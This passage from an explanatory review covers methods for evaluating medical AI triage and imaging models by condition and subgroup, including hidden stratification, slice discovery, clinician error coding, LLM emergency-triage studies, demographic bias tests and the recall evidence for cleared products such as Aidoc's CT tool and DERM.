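In July, Wu and colleagues replaced Restraint with severity-weighted precision. Mild, moderate and severe errors now have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and recommendations of uncertain value have a reduced weight. The researchers chose these numbers for the stable model ranking they produced, not because they had measured a severe harm as 24 times worse than a mild one. Penalising long answers hardly changed the ranking, which is fairly strong evidence that the top models did not reach their positions by writing more.

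Every patient in the dental test needed at least one referral, so the test can't show how often a model would refer someone who needs none. The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, run by the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, includes such people. Of its 900 synthetic patients, 640 need prompt attention and 260 do not, so a program that flagged everyone would be wrong about 260 of them. Adding patients with healthy mouths to the dental test would also expose a model that refers everyone, and these patients are much easier to find than patients with jaw tumours.

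## Finding failing groups that no label marks

Unlike jaw tumours in the dental referral test, hidden subgroups have no label, so even a full table of scores by category will not show that a model is failing on one.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification. Their clearest example is the collapsed lung. They took an existing model for the chest X-ray collection that Kale and Bajwa later used. A radiologist marked which collapsed lungs in the test set had a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. The model ranked an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without 87% of the time overall, but 94% of the time when the patient had a drain and 77% when the patient did not.

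Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. Most of the score therefore came from patients who had already been diagnosed and treated. Triage software is meant for the other 20%, who are in much more danger.

### Three ways to look

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three methods of finding such groups.

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
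|---|---|---|
| Completing the label scheme | Experts list the subgroups that matter and label every test case | Subgroups the experts did not think of |
| Auditing errors by hand | A doctor looks through the model's mistakes for patterns | Rare subgroups and patterns the doctor does not notice |
| Clustering | A program sorts cases into groups, and the tester compares their error rates | Subgroups that the program cannot tell apart |

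Completing the label scheme revealed the groups of hip fractures on which the model performed poorly. During the hand audit, a radiologist noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs were in patients without a chest drain. Clustering alone then produced a similar split: 17% of patients in the cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors.

Clustering failed to reveal a failing group in a collection of bone X-rays. The model was much worse at recognising worn joints as abnormal than at recognising abnormal X-rays in general, but worn joints made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference too small to notice. Part of the model's weakness came from the labels, which marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal. A failing group is also not always important, since missing a worn joint is seldom dangerous.

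### Slice discovery, step by step

Later researchers mostly developed the clustering method, under the name slice discovery. A slice is a group of cases that share some feature, and the aim is to find slices on which a model does badly without knowing the feature beforehand. There are four steps:

1. An existing image model converts each test image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images.
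2. A program groups the cases by embedding and by the kind of error the model made.
3. A person or a program describes what the cases in each group have in common.
4. The tester collects new cases that fit the description and checks whether the model does badly on them too.

The last step guards against groups that look bad only by chance.

Most of this research tests image classifiers that answer one fixed question. Testers can use the same methods on a multimodal model by first converting its written answers to "yes" or "no".

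Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a widely used version of the grouping step. Their program looks for the groups that maximise

ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The index i runs over the cases and j over the groups, and P(Sⱼ) is the share of cases in group j. The other three terms are the probabilities of case i's embedding zᵢ, true label yᵢ and model answer ŷᵢ for a member of group j. The embedding's term is a probability density from a bell curve in many dimensions. The symbol φ stands for everything the program adjusts, such as the size and centre of each group. The program estimates how likely each case is to belong to each group, recalculates the groups from those estimates, and repeats until ℓ stops rising.

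The tester chooses γ, which sets how much the labels and answers count compared with the image. Suppose all the cases are collapsed lungs and the program has two groups of equal size. The model answers "yes" for 95% of group A, mostly patients with drains, and for 30% of group B, mostly patients without. It answers "no" for a new case. If a and b measure how well the new image fits groups A and B, the probability that the case belongs to B is

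b × 0.70^γ ÷ (a × 0.05^γ + b × 0.70^γ).

| γ | Image fits A slightly better (a = 0.6, b = 0.4) | Image fits A much better (a = 0.99, b = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1% |
| 1 | 90% | 12% |
| 10 | over 99% | over 99% |

The error has no effect on the grouping when γ = 0, but when γ = 10 it alone determines the grouping in this example, so group B would fill up with misses that may have nothing else in common. A high γ is often less extreme in practice, because real embeddings have many dimensions and a and b can differ by far larger factors than they do here.

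To describe a group, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average for the group's most common category. It then picks the phrase that best matches the result. It can match phrases to images because the embedding model was trained on images and text together.

### How often the search succeeds

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems in which they knew the failing slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, a simple method that sorted cases only by true label and model answer did better than Domino when the failure came from a misleading feature, the type of failure that chest drains cause. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give users "a false sense of security".

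Using other information alongside the image can help. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to radiology reports and metadata (recorded details such as the direction of the X-ray). They trained chest X-ray models to fail on a chosen group in one of three ways. The table shows what share of the ten leading cases in the best slice belonged to that group, on average. The bottom row gives the group's share of all the model's errors.

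| Information used | Misleading feature | Rare in training | Wrong labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Metadata | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| No grouping | 47% | 30% | 67% |

The 91% overstates how well the search works in general, because the rare group consisted of side-view X-rays and the metadata recorded the view. With wrong labels, more than half of the metadata-only runs produced no valid slice. Each test set had 300 images, 60 of them from the failing group, and every version improved when the failing group grew to 90. A search is unlikely to work for an emergency with only five failing cases, since even 60 can be too few.

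People can also misread a slice that the program found. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students slices of everyday photographs and asked them to describe where the model failed. The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that type of object. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 35% of those based on randomly selected errors.

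A slice that looked consistent was no more likely to lead to a correct description. Even when at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, only 60% of the descriptions were correct. This is probably because these programs pick out errors, so a slice may show ten photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out fifty that it got right. The three students who saw each slice all gave the same description only a quarter of the time. Doctors would know more about X-rays than these students did, but they would face the same selection of errors.

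### Searches in real medical images

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applied a simplified Domino to a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The researchers formed 15 groups on one set of images and measured performance on a separate set of 22,281. Recall was 47% overall. It ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by metadata such as age, sex and race, but from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups.

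Much of that wider range arises because the method uses the model's own answers to form the groups. A group containing only patients for whom the model answered "no" would have a recall of zero by definition. The group with 98% recall had a specificity of 2%, so the model was answering "yes" to almost everyone in it. A fairer comparison is how often, within each group, the model ranks a patient with an enlarged heart above one without. This ranged from 67% to 89% in the discovered groups and from 82% to 88% in the metadata groups, and only one group differed significantly from the rest.

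The group with 10% recall contained many men with a high body mass index. The researchers suggest that doctors should check such patients by hand, which is a sensible precaution. But the width of the confidence interval implies that the group had only about 35 patients with an enlarged heart, and the link with weight does not show that weight caused the misses. Some groups had no explanation. In one, with 22% recall, no recorded detail was strongly associated with membership.

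The choice of embedding model also changed which groups the search found. A general model produced the group of heavy men. A biomedical model missed that group but produced a group of older patients for whom recall was 17%, as well as several groups with lung disease. Either model alone would have given an incomplete list, so it is worth running the search with several.

A model can also fail a group by raising too many false alarms. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) found a group of 738 skin images that a model classified correctly only 5% of the time. Only 17 of the images showed the disease, so at least 680 of the errors must have been false alarms. The 5% accuracy gives almost no information about whether the model detected the disease in those 17 images.

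### Grouping X-rays by their texture

Some failures may come from effects of the imaging machine that doctors can't see and embeddings may ignore. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, therefore grouped X-rays by texture. They used a Fourier transform to separate each image into coarse and fine patterns, then measured the average pattern strength at each level of detail. These averages gave each X-ray a profile, and they grouped X-rays whose profiles had similar shapes.

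They trained models on X-rays from one American hospital system and tested them on collections from elsewhere. On one of these collections, the model for detecting fluid around the lung ranked pairs correctly 83.5% of the time overall, but only 64.5% in the texture group where it did worst. Groups by age, sex and view all scored between 82% and 86%, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

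Halimi and colleagues merged all groups with fewer than ten images into one leftover group, which, according to their figures, also scored 64.5%. The worst group therefore appears to be this leftover group, whose images share little except that each is unusual, so the 64.5% is less informative than it seems. In a Spanish collection, the leftover group scored below average for one finding and above average for the other two. An unusual texture does not reliably predict a mistake, though it may be a good reason to ask a doctor to look at an X-ray.

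### Guessing the missing metadata

Hospital files often lack details a tester needs, such as age or image quality. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li et al., 2026) introduces CAPRA, a method that estimates these details from the image. It predicts the probability that an image belongs to each group, such as each age band, and corrects those probabilities using a small set of images whose details are known. The tester can then compare error rates between the estimated groups. For eye photographs, metadata for 2% to 5% of the images gave most of the benefit.

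Li and colleagues also had the true metadata, so they could compare both versions of the groups. The gaps below are percentage-point differences in model performance.

| Images | Estimated group agrees with the true one | Gap between true groups | Gap between estimated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 83% | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| Skin photographs | 82% | 33.4 | 10.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 71% | 6.3 | 22.5 |

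On skin photographs, the gap between the estimated groups was only a third of the real gap. Sorting errors tend to shrink gaps because they mix the groups. If a model fails on 10% of one group and 40% of another of equal size, and the program puts 80% of the patients in the right group, the apparent failure rates are 16% and 34%. On the other two collections, the estimated groups exaggerated the gap, perhaps because images that are hard to sort are also hard to diagnose. CAPRA can therefore suggest where to look, but confirming the size of a gap requires real metadata.

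Training with CAPRA's groups raised accuracy in the worst group in 14 of 15 comparisons, but raised balanced accuracy in only 11. CAPRA may miss failures in rare emergencies because it considers only features that somebody has named, and its search for the worst groups leaves out any with fewer than 20 cases.

### Using reports as clues

Language models can propose features that nobody has named. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) compare the average embedding of the cases a model got right with that of the cases it got wrong. They search a large set of radiology reports for the 100 sentences that best match the difference, and ask GPT-4o to infer from these sentences what feature the model relies on. They then find the images that seem to lack that feature and check whether the model's error rate is higher on those images.

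For collapsed lungs, many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes. The model was right for about 98% of the patients who seemed to have a tube and 31% of those who seemed not to. The paper also reports 60% for patients without a tube. The two figures probably differ because the 31% comes from groups that the program formed itself. Retraining with the proposed features raised the 60% to 76%.

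Ghosh and colleagues already knew about the chest tubes, so this success does not show how often the method would find an unknown problem. A test on mammograms is more encouraging. After reading the technical data stored with each image, the language model suggested that the format for pixel brightness might matter, and accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between two formats. Few doctors would have thought to check this. But the method depends on text, so it cannot find a feature that no report or file mentions.

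### Having clinicians read the errors

By reviewing cases in a structured way, clinicians can explain failures that a program only groups together. Their sample should include every miss in a critical category, a random selection of other misses, and a similar number of apparent successes. If 70% of the missed collapsed lungs have no drain, that is a useful clue only if the share is lower among the collapsed lungs the model detected. The model can also be right for the wrong reason, such as recognising the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Reviewing some X-rays that were labelled normal and that the model also classified as normal may reveal conditions that nobody labelled.

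The clinicians then need a short list of causes with a clear criterion for each. Testers can adapt the lists for medical images in *MedEvo* (2026) and *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). In the table, the first two codes come from *MedEvo*, the next two come from *RadLE*, and the last is an addition for triage.

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Missed finding | The answer never mentions something important that is visible |
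| Omitted evidence | The answer mentions a finding but ignores it in the reasoning |
| Premature closure | The model settles on one explanation too early |
| Findings and summary disagree | The conclusion contradicts the description |
| Wrong urgency | The model recognises the danger but advises waiting |

At least two clinicians should code each case separately before they discuss it. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance. It equals (p − c) ÷ (1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share expected by chance. Suppose each clinician uses the code "wrong urgency" for 5 of 100 cases, but only 2 of those cases are the same. They agree on whether the code applies in 94 cases, but chance would give 90.5, so kappa is only 0.37. A rare code can therefore be unreliable even when overall agreement is high, so the tester should report kappa for each code.

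In *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025) had neurologists classify 100 wrong answers to difficult neurology cases. In 51% the model had identified the key findings but combined them badly, and in 27% it had misread the image. In the dental referral test, overlooked findings were the most common error, so a team can't assume that the main cause is the same in its own specialty. The neurologists classified only wrong answers, so the study didn't measure how often the same faulty reasoning led to a correct one.

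A cause that clinicians propose may also be a proxy for another. Older women, for example, may differ from younger ones in breast density as well as age. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for density, race and age in mammograms and found that distorted breast tissue still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. This makes the distortion a more credible cause than a simple comparison would.

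### Conditions missing from the test set

None of these searches can find failures on a condition missing from the test set. If a condition occurs in one in 5,000 patients, a random test set of 1,000 patients has an 82% chance of containing no cases. Even the 22,281 images in the enlarged-heart study would contain only four or five cases on average, with about a 2% chance of ten or more. A clustering program would probably put those few cases into a larger group, where they would barely affect the group's score.

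Doctors can help find gaps in the test set before anyone runs the model by listing the dangerous conditions and the important forms of each. The tester then counts the test cases for every entry on the list. If an entry has no cases, the model's performance on it is unknown. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* similarly advises marking important subsets of the test data and evaluating each one separately.

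A list can look complete but still omit groups its writers didn't think of. For example, specialists listing the forms of a collapsed lung would probably include small and large ones, but might well leave out those already treated with a drain, since the drain isn't part of the disease. Lists also go out of date as new treatments and diseases appear.

Synthetic cases can fill an empty row quickly. A doctor can write a vignette, or an engineer can edit an image to add or remove a finding. If the model fails on a realistic synthetic case, it is worth looking for real ones. Passing is weaker evidence, because artificial changes are often easier to detect than natural ones. To check the search in the enlarged-heart study, the researchers added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to some X-rays, and the search separated every combination. They had designed these marks to affect the model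 strongly, so the result does not show that the search would find a subtle problem. Editing can also change too little, as when Gurram's software left traces of the lesions it was supposed to erase.

Targeted collection of real cases gives the strongest evidence, but only if the new cases differ from the comparison cases in the disease and little else. If every patient with a rare disease comes from one specialist hospital, a model could score perfectly by detecting that hospital's scanner. Overlap between training and test images is a related risk. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports a model that made no errors on a small test set of brain scans from patients with rare neurological diseases. The researchers had removed identical files, but they had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring slices of the same brain could have been in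 both the training and test sets. They warn that this may explain the perfect score. A tester can reduce both risks by collecting comparison patients from the same hospital and scanner, and by keeping all of a patient's images out of the test set if any of them was used in training.

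## Patient records and systems in use

Testers who want real cases in their natural proportions can use a hospital's existing records. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) used 39,375 emergency department visits at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. Seven language models from 2025 received each patient's age, symptoms and any vital signs the physicians had recorded (such as pulse and oxygen level), but no images. Each model had to rate urgency from 1 (needs life-saving treatment now) to 5 (can wait), choose one of 15 clinics, and predict whether the hospital would admit the patient. The researchers compared the answers with the decisions of the 25 physicians who had triaged the patients.

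The metric for urgency was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the distance between the two levels, so rating a level 1 patient as level 3 counts four times as much as rating them as level 2.

DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 had the highest kappa, 0.47 each, although DeepSeek chose the physicians' exact level for 59% of patients and Gemini for only 44%. GPT-5 in its fast "Instant" mode matched 40% exactly but had a kappa of 0.18. A model can match the physicians' level for many patients by giving most of them the most common level, but doing so does not raise kappa.

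These figures exclude answers in the wrong format, which made up 9.6% of DeepSeek's answers. In an emergency department, each one would leave a patient without a triage level.

### Results by clinic

Nedos and colleagues report F1 scores by clinic for Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at choosing clinics. Overall, it chose the same clinic as the physicians for 67% of patients.

| Clinic | F1 |
|---|---|
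| Ophthalmology | 0.87 |
| Paediatrics | 0.85 |
| Ear, nose and throat | 0.81 |
| Cardiology | 0.74 |
| Neurology | 0.71 |
| Internal medicine | 0.65 |
| Fast track (minor problems) | 0.24 |
| Shock room (patients in immediate danger) | 0.19 |
| Orthopaedics | 0.02 |

The orthopaedics score means little, because the hospital has no orthopaedics department and treats only a few urgent cases. The shock room's F1 of 0.19 is more worrying. F1 alone does not give the miss rate, since the same score could come from a recall of about 10% with no false alarms or a recall of 100% with about nine in ten alarms false. But the paper describes recall as low, with many of these patients sent to internal medicine instead.

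The researchers suggest that missing vital signs lowered the models' performance. That seems unlikely to explain the shock room result, because they also report that physicians mainly skipped these measurements for patients with clearly minor problems. A more likely cause is the list of clinics, which defines some options by organ and others by severity. The instructions did not explain which patients belong in the shock room, and for someone with a severe heart attack both "cardiology" and "shock room" are reasonable answers. A model could also have sent such a patient to the wrong clinic while correctly rating the urgency as level 1. Scoring clinic and urgency together would show how many of the sickest patients the model put at risk.

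Averages over all patients can hide under-triage here too. All seven models rated patients as more urgent on average than the physicians did, yet GPT-5 Instant predicted admission for fewer than 25% of the patients whom physicians admitted, compared with about 75% for Claude Sonnet 4. Serious errors on the urgency scale can also disappear in an average, because rating ten mild cases one level too high cancels out rating five critical cases two levels too low.

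### What agreement with physicians measures

The study scored models against the physicians' decisions, so it measures how often a model agrees with them. Suppose physicians under-triage 17 of 100 strokes, close to the share that Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate doctors miss or diagnose late. A model that copied every decision would score 100% while under-triaging the same 17 patients, and a model that rated all 100 correctly would score 83%.

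Nedos and colleagues did not follow the patients after triage, so their study can't show whether the patients whom a model rated as less urgent got worse, or whether the physicians sent home anyone who later turned out to be seriously ill. No second physician rated the same patients, but emergency physicians disagreed widely on a third of the AcuityBench cases, so a kappa of 0.47 may be closer to human agreement than it looks.

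The choice of hospital can reverse the direction of the errors. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on records from American and Korean hospitals.

| Records | Source of the correct level | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 1,000 patients | Nurses' decisions at the time | 31.8% | 11.4% |
| Korean, 580 patients | Experts' later agreement | 12.8% | 35.2% |

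The two countries use different triage scales and the patients differ, so the table does not show which cause matters most. Adding 40 similar past cases from the American hospital to each question lowered under-triage there to 14.3% and raised over-triage to 18.4%. Much of the apparent error may therefore come from missing information about local practice. A hospital that tests a model on another hospital's records could misjudge whether the model is too cautious.

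### The same patient with a different sex or race

Lee and colleagues also tested whether models underestimate how urgently some groups of patients need care. They took about 190 real emergency patients and made 12 versions of each, changing only sex and race. In the table, a lower number means more urgent.

| Model | Group rated most urgent | Group rated least urgent | Gap in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
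| GPT-4o mini | Native Hawaiian women (2.38) | White men (3.05) | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Native Hawaiian women (2.17) | American Indian men (2.80) | 0.63 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Black women (2.52) | White and Asian men (3.10) | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Hispanic men (2.89) | American Indian men and women (3.18) | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hispanic men (2.81) | Black men (2.90) | 0.08 |
| o3-mini | Native Hawaiian women (2.84) | Native Hawaiian men (2.91) | 0.07 |
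| Llama 3.1 70B | American Indian and Native Hawaiian men (2.46) | White men (2.52) | 0.06 |

The paper's figures show white men as the lowest-ranked group in only three of the seven models, although the paper describes them as lowest in all seven. The differences for Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini were not statistically significant. Comparing the highest and lowest of 12 groups also exaggerates the typical gap. Still, the symptoms were identical, so the large gaps in the top rows must come from the words for sex and race. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced its gap to about 0.2.

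All seven models are old, and the study of ChatGPT Health found no significant effect of race or gender. The method is worth repeating on newer models, preferably with results reported by condition. An average gap of 0.66 could mean that two-thirds of patients moved by one level, or that fewer patients moved by two or three. Only the second pattern would be likely to send someone with a life-threatening condition to the back of the queue, and the averages don't show which pattern occurred.

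### Cleared software that flags several findings

Image-flagging software has much better published results by condition. Aidoc announced a mean recall of 97% over 11 CT findings. AuntMinnie's article on the announcement left out the lowest value, which the FDA's clearance summary gives as 94.0%, for kidney stones that block the flow of urine. In March 2026 the FDA cleared a version for four more findings, including a collapsed lung. Both versions use the same kind of foundation model and only flag images.

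The table gives eight of the 15 findings, including the five with the lowest recall. The numbers missed follow from the published percentages.

| Finding on CT | Cases | Missed | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney stone blocking urine | 150 | 9 | 94.0% (88.9–97.2%) |
| Collapsed lung | 134 | 7 | 94.8% (89.5–97.9%) |
| Abscess in the abdomen or pelvis | 139 | 7 | 95.0% (89.9–98.0%) |
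| Blocked small bowel | 154 | 7 | 95.5% (90.9–98.2%) |
| Fluid around the heart | 138 | 5 | 96.4% (91.7–98.8%) |
| Bowel losing its blood supply, or gas in the bowel wall | 146 | 5 | 96.6% (92.2–98.9%) |
| Large aortic aneurysm | 138 | 4 | 97.1% (92.7–99.2%) |
| Injured spleen | 140 | 1 | 99.3% (96.1–100%) |

This is strong evidence against a complete failure on any listed finding, and results for individual findings differed very little from the average. Aidoc ran the tests itself, but three radiologists set the correct answers, and each finding had at least 134 cases.

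Performance could be poor in some subgroups without the summaries showing it. One score covers both loss of blood supply to the bowel, which can kill within hours, and gas in the bowel wall, which is sometimes harmless. If only 20 of the 146 cases involved a loss of blood supply without gas, and all five misses were among them, recall for that group would be 75%. The summary for collapsed lungs likewise doesn't separate results by the size of the collapse or by whether the patient already had a chest drain.

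Innolitics (2025) reports that a competing tool from a2z Radiology AI detected a blocked small bowel with a recall of 88.9% (81.2% to 93.7%). The two companies used different scans, so the gap of about seven points from Aidoc's result may not reflect a difference in the software. Hall's article on a2z's newer tool, which covers nine findings, gives no recall for any of them.

### Settings and combined false alarms

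A published recall applies only to the setting the company used to measure it. Aidoc's tool has five settings, and the FDA summary reports results for each. At the setting used for the published recall, the tool missed 7 of 134 collapsed lung cases and raised 6 false alarms on the 146 other scans. The most sensitive setting would have missed 2 cases and raised 16 false alarms, while the least sensitive would have missed 15 and raised 2. A hospital that switches to a less sensitive setting because staff complain about alarms could double its misses without changing the software.

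Checking for many findings also produces more false alarms. Aidoc advertises a mean specificity of 98%, or about one false alarm per 50 scans for each finding, and a scan with none of the 11 findings can trigger a false alarm for any of them. If these errors were independent, multiplying the 11 published specificities would give a 76% chance of no false alarm, so about one such scan in four would raise at least one. The true rate is probably lower, because one unusual scan may set off several false alarms and the test's comparison scans included patients with other diseases.

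Aidoc also measured how quickly alerts arrived, 45 seconds on average for the first 11 findings. The summaries don't include data for any finding on how much sooner doctors treated patients or whether more patients survived.

### A skin-cancer system that can discharge patients

Aidoc's software leaves every scan in the radiologist's queue, but DERM, which Skin Analytics makes for the British health service, can remove patients from the urgent cancer pathway. A nurse or photographer takes a magnified picture of a suspicious patch of skin, and DERM classifies it as one of three cancers, a possible early stage of cancer, or benign. If DERM runs without a human check, patients with a "benign" result leave the pathway, so someone whose cancer it misses can be sent home.

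McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, report results from British clinics between December 2023 and November 2025. All of them work for Skin Analytics.

| Type of lesion | Cases | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,889 | 96.9% (96.1–97.6%) |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% (97.5–98.6%) |
| Basal cell carcinoma (seldom fatal) | 5,420 | 97.9% (97.5–98.2%) |
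| Pre-cancerous lesions | 2,651 | 94.6% (93.7–95.4%) |

Recall was 98.1% for melanomas that had grown into deeper skin. The test included far more cases than most in this field, so the confidence intervals are narrow.

The table has no row for rarer skin cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma, which is aggressive and often fatal, and DERM has no label for them. DERM may still flag them as one of the common cancers, which would be enough to get the patient seen, but these data do not show how often it does. NICE, which advises the health service on new treatments and devices, includes rare skin cancers in its assessment of DERM, according to its committee papers. But *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (NICE, 2025) gives recall figures only for all cancers together or for melanoma.

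An American device, DermaSensor, excludes rare skin cancers, according to Innolitics (2024). This restriction offers little protection, because the family doctor using the device would have to recognise the rare cancer first.

### When clinics check only the flagged patients

Real-world recall can look perfect if doctors investigate only the patients whom the software flags. Suppose the software checks lesions in 10,000 people, 50 of whom have a certain cancer, and flags 500 people, including 35 of the 50. If doctors investigate only those 500 and find all 35 cancers, recall appears to be 100% when it is actually 70%, because the 15 missed cancers are not counted.

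| Whom the clinic investigates | Cancers it knows about | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 35 | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Flagged patients, and five others who come back later | 40 | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Everybody | 50 | 35 of 50 (70%) |

This error is called verification bias. It doesn't require dishonesty, since few clinics would biopsy 9,500 people who seem healthy. The other 15 patients may find out at another hospital, or die without anyone connecting the death to the earlier result.

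Checking a random sample of the cleared patients helps, but the sample must be large when the condition is rare. If the clinic checked 5% of the 9,500, it would have a 46% chance of finding none of the 15 missed cancers (0.95¹⁵). Checking 20%, or 1,900 people, would lower that chance to 3.5%.

Skin Analytics avoided the simplest form of the problem by having a dermatologist review every lesion in the study. But only 77.5% of the 116,419 lesions had a known outcome, and a dermatologist's opinion was enough to count a lesion as benign. A melanoma that DERM and the dermatologist both classified as a harmless mole would therefore count as a correct result. About 78,000 lesions with a known outcome are outside the four groups in the table. If one in 1,000 of them were a melanoma missed in this way, melanoma recall would fall from 96.9% to about 93%.

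NIHR ARC KSS, a health research partnership in south-east England, evaluated DERM with dermatologists checking the patients it would have discharged. The dermatologists overturned 754 of these decisions (36%), and seven of those patients had cancer, mostly a low-risk kind. That is about one cancer for every 300 patients DERM would have discharged. The partnership looked for the dermatologists' mistakes among patients who returned within six months, which would miss slow-growing cancers and anyone who went elsewhere.

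Some reports use negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who are free of the disease. McLauchlan and colleagues give 99.9% for melanoma. This measure is almost useless for rare conditions, because if a cancer occurs in one lesion in 5,000, a program that cleared every lesion would have a negative predictive value of 99.98%.

### Patients with too few cases or none

Even a large service collects some cases slowly. NICE reports that fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. If that share applies to melanoma, the 1,889 melanomas in two years of DERM data include fewer than ten in people from these groups. If DERM missed none of nine such melanomas, its true miss rate for these groups could still be as high as 28%.

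NICE has given Skin Analytics three years to collect more evidence. At the same pace, that would add about 14 such melanomas. The company's recent data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small and requires a health professional to review these patients' results.

DERM also can't assess about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway, including those under hair, around nails, or on the palms and soles. People from Black and Asian groups are more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, where the risk of cancer is higher. Patients with lesions that DERM can't assess usually go straight to a dermatologist, so DERM's recall doesn't measure their care.

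### Doctors without the model

A miss rate is hard to judge without knowing how many cases doctors would miss on their own. NICE cites two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists.

| | Recall for cancer (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First study: DERM | 96.0% (92.6–98.0%) | 45.0% |
| First study: dermatologists in person | 93.8% (90.0–96.3%) | 77.4% |
| Second study: DERM | 94.0% (84.7–98.1%) | 73.3% |
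| Second study: dermatologists using photographs | 97.0% (88.7–99.5%) | 71.9% |

The intervals for recall overlap in both studies, so neither shows that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do or proves that it is equally good. In the first study, DERM would have kept 55% of patients without cancer on the urgent pathway, compared with 23% for the dermatologists.

A study of other skin models shows why the type of error matters as much as the total. It compared the models with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases, including rare and atypical ones, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the PanDerm model had the best balanced accuracy for separating cancer from benign lesions, 82%, with a specificity of 94%. Because balanced accuracy is the average of recall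 and specificity, PanDerm's recall must have been only about 70%. The physicians accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, which is usually the better choice when a miss can be fatal.

In emergency care, even a mediocre tool might help with conditions that doctors often miss. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that doctors miss or diagnose late 62% of spinal abscesses. Suppose a tool missed 30% of them and doctors acted on every alert. If its misses were unrelated to the doctors' own, both would miss about 19%. If it missed only patients whom the doctors also missed, the figure would be 30%. The real benefit depends on how many of the doctors' misses the tool catches for each condition. Neither the two studies of emergency records nor the FDA summaries for Aidoc's tools report that number.

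## Designing and reporting an evaluation by category

A hospital that needs results for each dangerous condition will usually have to produce some of them itself. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this through an audit, which developers can also run. Auditors define what the software is for, map the ways it could fail, gather data and documents, test it, and decide what to do about the failures. A hospital usually can't change the model, but it can change which patients it is used for and who checks its output.

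Adapted to rare emergencies, the work has eight steps:

1. List the dangerous conditions with clinicians.
2. Rank them by how much harm a miss would do and how soon.
3. Fix the categories, the labels and the pass rules.
4. Collect enough cases in each category.
5. Run the model.
6. Read every miss in a critical category.
7. Decide what to do about each category that fails.
8. Keep checking after release.

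The list, the ranking and the rules have to come before the results, so that nobody can fit them to the scores.

### Listing and ranking the dangers

Aircraft and car makers have long used failure mode and effects analysis to find hazards before anything goes wrong, and hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*). A team identifies how each step of a task could fail. It then scores each possible failure for severity, frequency and how likely staff are to notice it in time, and usually multiplies the scores to get a "risk priority number".

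Liu and colleagues take their main example from an audit of software that detects hip fractures. The auditors scored the severity and frequency of failures from 1 to 4, with a frequency of 4 meaning several times a day and 1 meaning at most once in six months. They did not score how likely staff were to notice a failure, because staff could not easily have detected most of them.

Multiplying the scores works against rare emergencies, as this invented example on the same scales shows.

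| Failure in chest X-ray triage | Severity | Frequency | Product | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed collapsed lung | 4 | 1 | 4 | Hours |
| False alarm for an enlarged heart | 1 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Missed lung nodule | 3 | 2 | 6 | Months |

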